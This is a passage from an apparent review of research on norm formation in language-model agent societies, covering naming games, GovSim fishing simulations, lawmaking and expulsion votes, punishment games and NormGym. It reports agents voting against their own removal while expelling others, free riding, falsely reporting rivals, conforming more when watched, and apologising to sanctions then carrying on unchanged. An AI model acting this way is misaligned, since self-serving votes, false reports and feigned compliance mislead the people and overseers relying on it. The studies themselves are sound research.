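Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may have been reproducing published results. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the rules resembled anything in social science. Most models identified a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the whole group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the labels would not rule out their objection, because a model can recognise the game's structure.

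Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models they asked all assumed a single opponent. If every agent had kept its first successful letter, as those models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. A model reciting the known outcome would also have kept an established convention, but small minorities overturned several.

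The reply makes it unlikely that the agents recited the group's result, but it doesn't show that they worked out the rule each one follows, which is to repeat a choice after a match and switch after a mismatch. They could have learned that rule from text. Where the rule came from may not matter much for the origin of conventions, since the group's choice still depends on who meets whom, but it matters a great deal for acceptance, which is supposed to be each agent's own judgement.

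Later controls separate recall from response more directly. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve small open-weight models through several classic experiments. In the naming game, six models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. Every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and in the five models whose records survived, the first twenty interactions all matched on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, those five models still reached a convention, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so a shared list order does not explain their results.

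Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs of familiar games so that the well-known behaviour was no longer the best choice. In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating was always better. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds. Last-round defection is common in the ordinary game, but here it gained the agent nothing. In an ultimatum game that gave the responder 40 points for refusing, only one of the twelve models refused offers below 40 and accepted the rest. It was also the only one trained to reason at length before answering. These models are far weaker than the best current ones, so the results are more useful for choosing controls than for predicting what today's largest models would do.

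### Agents designed to adopt norms

In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) built the first architecture meant to cover every stage of a norm among language-model agents, with separate modules for creating, spreading, evaluating and complying with norms. They tested it in a simulated town called Smallville. A few agents, the "norm entrepreneurs", write norms that fit their own character descriptions, such as "no smoking indoors", and rate their importance from 1 to 100. When an entrepreneur sees another agent break one of its norms, it starts a conversation with that agent. The other agent looks for norms in what it has heard or observed and evaluates any it finds.

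In every run, all the agents came to accept and follow some norms, and conflicts almost disappeared. In one case, an experienced smoker gradually accepted the ban on indoor smoking and later reminded another agent of it.

The evaluation module checks whether a norm matches the conversation or thought it came from, whether the agent already holds it, whether its type is labelled correctly and whether it conflicts with norms the agent already holds. It does not judge whether the norm is worth having. Nor does it test either condition in Boella and van der Torre's definition of acceptance, which requires that the norm fulfils the agent's desires and that others will comply. Ordinary agents start with no norms, so the conflict check can find nothing at first. It also does not cover the smoker's fondness for cigarettes, because that is a preference and not a stored norm.

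The norms an agent accepts are included in the input to its later plans, so compliance is partly instruction-following. Universal acceptance therefore shows that the architecture spreads norms well. The agents would have given stronger evidence of judgement if they had rejected some norms, such as one that helped its author and harmed everyone else.

### Punishment and free riding

Sanctions have produced mixed results. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) had language-model agents play a version of Axelrod's metanorms game in which they discussed their strategies in words. Anagnou and Salge report that agents came to punish those who failed to punish defectors. But metanorms can support whatever the group already does, including cheating. When prompts made the agents very bold and very vengeful, two of ten runs ended with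 almost universal cheating, and agents punished anyone who punished a cheat, apparently because they saw such punishment as a disruption.

Anagnou and Salge also describe a 2025 study by Vallinder and Hughes, in which twelve copies of a model chose how much to give one another over twelve rounds. The better-scoring half survived each game, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, giving rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. When agents could spend resources to punish others, the Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while the Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished too much and lost resources.

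Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, came closer to testing whether agents accept a control system, because their agents could leave it. In each round, an agent joined an institution that allowed sanctions or one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into a common pool. Members of the sanctioning institution could pay to reward or punish one another. Models trained to reason, such as OpenAI's o1 series, cooperated far less than some conventional models.

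In Bin Tareaf's experiment, four agents running on small models played ten rounds of a similar game, and each could spend points to remove three times as many from another agent. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment and did not change in the two that never punished. In the human experiment used for comparison, the option raised contributions. In theory, a sanction can make a law quasi-stable on the assumption that agents respond to punishment by obeying, but these agents often did not.

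*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies competitive settings in which agents can report one another. Its simplest mechanism removes any agent that another agent reports, and a removed agent earns nothing more. False accusations are a problem for any kind of monitoring, and this mechanism makes the problem worse by giving every agent a reason to report innocent rivals, since one agent's loss is another's gain. The paper therefore also examines more robust mechanisms.

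### Agents that write laws and vote on them

Much of the work on rules that agents make for themselves uses GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents running on the same model share a resource that grows back unless they take too much. Even the best model of the time sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs, and the agents needed to be able to talk to each other to succeed.

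*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes a sentence that researchers added to the prompt in some runs, telling agents that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. This is close to the reasoning that Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum consider central to accepting a norm, in which an agent asks what would happen if everyone obeyed it. But because the researchers supplied the reasoning, these runs are not evidence that the agents reason this way unprompted.

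Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let language-model agents make laws. Five agents fish a lake for up to twelve rounds, and each needs seven fish per round. The fish they leave double in number, up to the lake's capacity. After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law written as a short Python program. A checker tests every proposal on a copy of the current situation and reports the effects. If a majority votes for a law, the system carries it out in every later round. Laws can limit catches, fine agents, redistribute savings or expel a member.

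Rehm used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs each per condition. The runs without lawmaking served as controls and still allowed conversation. The success rates below are the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving:

| Lake | Sustainable catch (35 needed) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
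| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Declining | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small for five | Falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain in the plentiful lake is suggestive but not firm, since it is no longer statistically significant after a correction for making six comparisons. In the smallest lake, 28 fish can feed exactly four agents. A group without savings could survive by expelling one member early, and the agents understood this well enough to draft such laws. They then voted them down:

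| Type of law | Share of 2,171 proposals | Share of these enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion, nobody yet affected | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Unlike the residents of Smallville, these agents can refuse a norm, and their refusals depend partly on whom the norm would harm. Qwen 3.5 122B supported its own bill 85% of the time when the preview named another agent as the victim, and 3% when it named Qwen itself. Majority voting allows a group to overrule the victim, whereas under the social delegation cycle's protocol, any agent facing expulsion could veto the law.

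Two changes each raised success in the smallest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%. The first let the models reason at length, which led them to propose and pass more expulsions. The second gave the group 100 units of savings at the start. The agents then passed laws to share these out, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The benefit of reasoning contrasts with the free riding in Piedrahita and colleagues' game. This may be because reasoning helps an agent exploit others when it chooses only its own contribution, but helps the group when it chooses a law that binds everyone.

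### How much wording changes a vote

Rehm also kept one expulsion law fixed and varied a single sentence added to the voters' prompt. Without an added sentence, agents approved their own removal 4% of the time when fish were plentiful and 34% of the time in the smallest lake, so they took some account of whether the sacrifice would achieve anything. But in the smallest lake, a sentence about duty to the community raised approval to 91%, and one telling agents to act in their own interest cut it to 2.5%.

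The timing of the removal mattered just as much. In another set of ballots, agents passed an expulsion 8.3% of the time when the preview named the victim and 54.7% of the time when the same removal would happen in a later round. Most agents noticed the delayed removal. Two thirds mentioned it in their written reasons, and the share rose to 80% when they saw the full program. Telling agents that the expelled agent would die lowered approval of removing another agent by only 10 percentage points, while a note that expulsion required evidence and a prior warning lowered it by 28.

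Such changes in presentation should matter little to an agent that accepts a norm by comparing its unfulfilled desires with and without that norm. Rehm's agents respond to consequences, but a sentence in the prompt about what to value can influence their votes more than the situation in the lake does. Their votes are therefore best read as a response to both the law and the prompt.

Other recent systems let agents write whole constitutions. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) ran 40 constitutional debates with six model families, which produced 627 clauses and a record of every vote. The drafts shared a core of provisions, but each family also showed its own legal leanings. In each debate, a single family played all six or seven characters, from the "Libertarian" to the "Communitarian", so agreement between them may reflect the model's habits more than any compromise between different desires.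 Debates between different families would help distinguish these explanations.

In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents all running on the model gpt-oss-120b can each propose two constitutional amendments per round and adopt them by simple majority. A control group has no constitution, which makes it possible to tell whether a rule changed behaviour or described what the agents would have done anyway. In *Emergence World* (2026), ten agents need a 70% majority to amend their constitution or to add or remove a member. This threshold protects existing norms better than a simple majority does, without giving any single agent a veto.

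### Complaints in an agent-only network

Outside the laboratory, researchers have looked for norms on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *MoltNet* (2026) examines what happened when posts from a token-trading scheme called mbc-20 flooded some Moltbook communities. Of the 60 communities that discussed the scheme but had not been invaded by it, 30 contained complaints, for example that every other post was spam. The paper interprets these complaints as agents enforcing shared norms through language.

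The complaints show that agents describe some behaviour as unwelcome, which is one of the two kinds of evidence that EMIL-A needs to recognise a norm. But complaints about spam are among the most common things people write online, so a model could reproduce them from its training text even with nothing at stake for it. Evidence that traders posted less after others objected would be stronger. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) also examines social responses, in this case to posts that encourage other agents to take action. Such observational studies cannot remove the objections to test whether behaviour changes.

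### Learning a norm that nobody could have read about

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newcomers can recognise a community's norms, using norms invented for the experiment so that agents cannot simply recall them. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or post office, with five to nine scripted agents who follow one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as avoiding a particular door or queuing in a zigzag. Agents can always break the norm, but a red cross then marks the offender for everyone to see. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. Researchers then test it in new situations, where it must finish its task without breaking the norm.

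| Newcomer | Finishes the task with no violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

The difference between the two results for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that it has more difficulty recognising the norm than obeying it. The models learned most from their own violations, less from seeing others penalised, and almost nothing from watching others obey. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this rule but dropped it only after being penalised for something else. Simulated agents that infer shared rules from others' behaviour make much better use of such evidence.

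Li and colleagues also had the scripted agents add a habit that no sanction supported. In tests on the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, the model never mistook the habit for the norm, although its performance dropped on two of them. This is good evidence against simple imitation, but it doesn't show acceptance, because the model, as the newcomer, has no say over the norm and can obey just to avoid penalties.

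### Separating acceptance from prompting and recall

Set against the three steps of the cycle, the experiments cover different parts of it:

| Study | Joint goal | Norm and sanctions | Could an agent refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | None, each maximises its own points | Shared letter, with a cost for mismatches | It could choose another letter |
| Ren and colleagues | None, norms come from individual values | Written norms, with verbal objections | Only if a consistency check failed |
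| Piedrahita and colleagues | Built into the game | Rewards and punishments by members | Yes, by joining the other institution |
| Rehm | Discussed, but not adopted as a separate step | Laws that the system carries out | It could vote no, but the majority binds it |
| Li and colleagues | None | Hidden norm with automatic penalties | It could disobey and take the penalty |

None of them begins by merging the agents' stated desires into a joint goal. Rehm's agents come closest to completing the rest of the cycle, since they write norms, attach sanctions to them and can reject them. But the system executes every enacted law, so agents never have to predict when they vote whether others will enforce it.

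Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for whether a group has a norm. First, the agents' behaviour must become more alike. Second, the shared behaviour must depend on what agents can do to one another, which researchers can check by removing the means of reward and punishment. A behaviour that survives the removal still counts if the same group maintained it earlier. Third, repeated runs under similar conditions must be able to end differently. By these tests, the original naming game produces a norm, but the very large groups that always choose the same word fail the third test.

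By design, these tests don't measure what goes on inside the agents, so a group could pass them without any agent having accepted a norm. Anagnou and Salge suggest also finding out where an agent's apparent concerns come from. Some come from the prompt, such as "maximise your points", and others from training, such as a tendency to agree with a majority. They describe an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which five of six models conformed more when, for instance, the ballot was named instead of secret or the vote would count in a performance review. An agent may therefore vote for a norm because other agents are watching. Secret ballots would remove that reason, and comparing a model before and after instruction training would show which stage of training produced the tendency to conform.

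A test of acceptance in Boella and van der Torre's sense would combine several of these controls. Suppose five agents share a storeroom and consider the rule "take only blue crates on odd days". None of them could have read about this rule, and its wording gives no hint of whether it is good. The researchers set up half the runs so that obeying keeps the room stocked, and the other half so that obeying empties it. The agents can learn which from a few trial days. Agents that vote for the rule equally often in both halves are merely agreeing. If they vote for it only where it helps, the researchers can report truthfully that several members broke the last rule, and see whether support falls as the compliance condition predicts. The votes should also stay the same when the researchers reword the proposal, a test on which Rehm's agents did badly.

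The experiment would then have to track what the agents do with the crates. Anagnou and Salge warn that a language-model agent may apologise and promise to change when sanctioned, then carry on as before.
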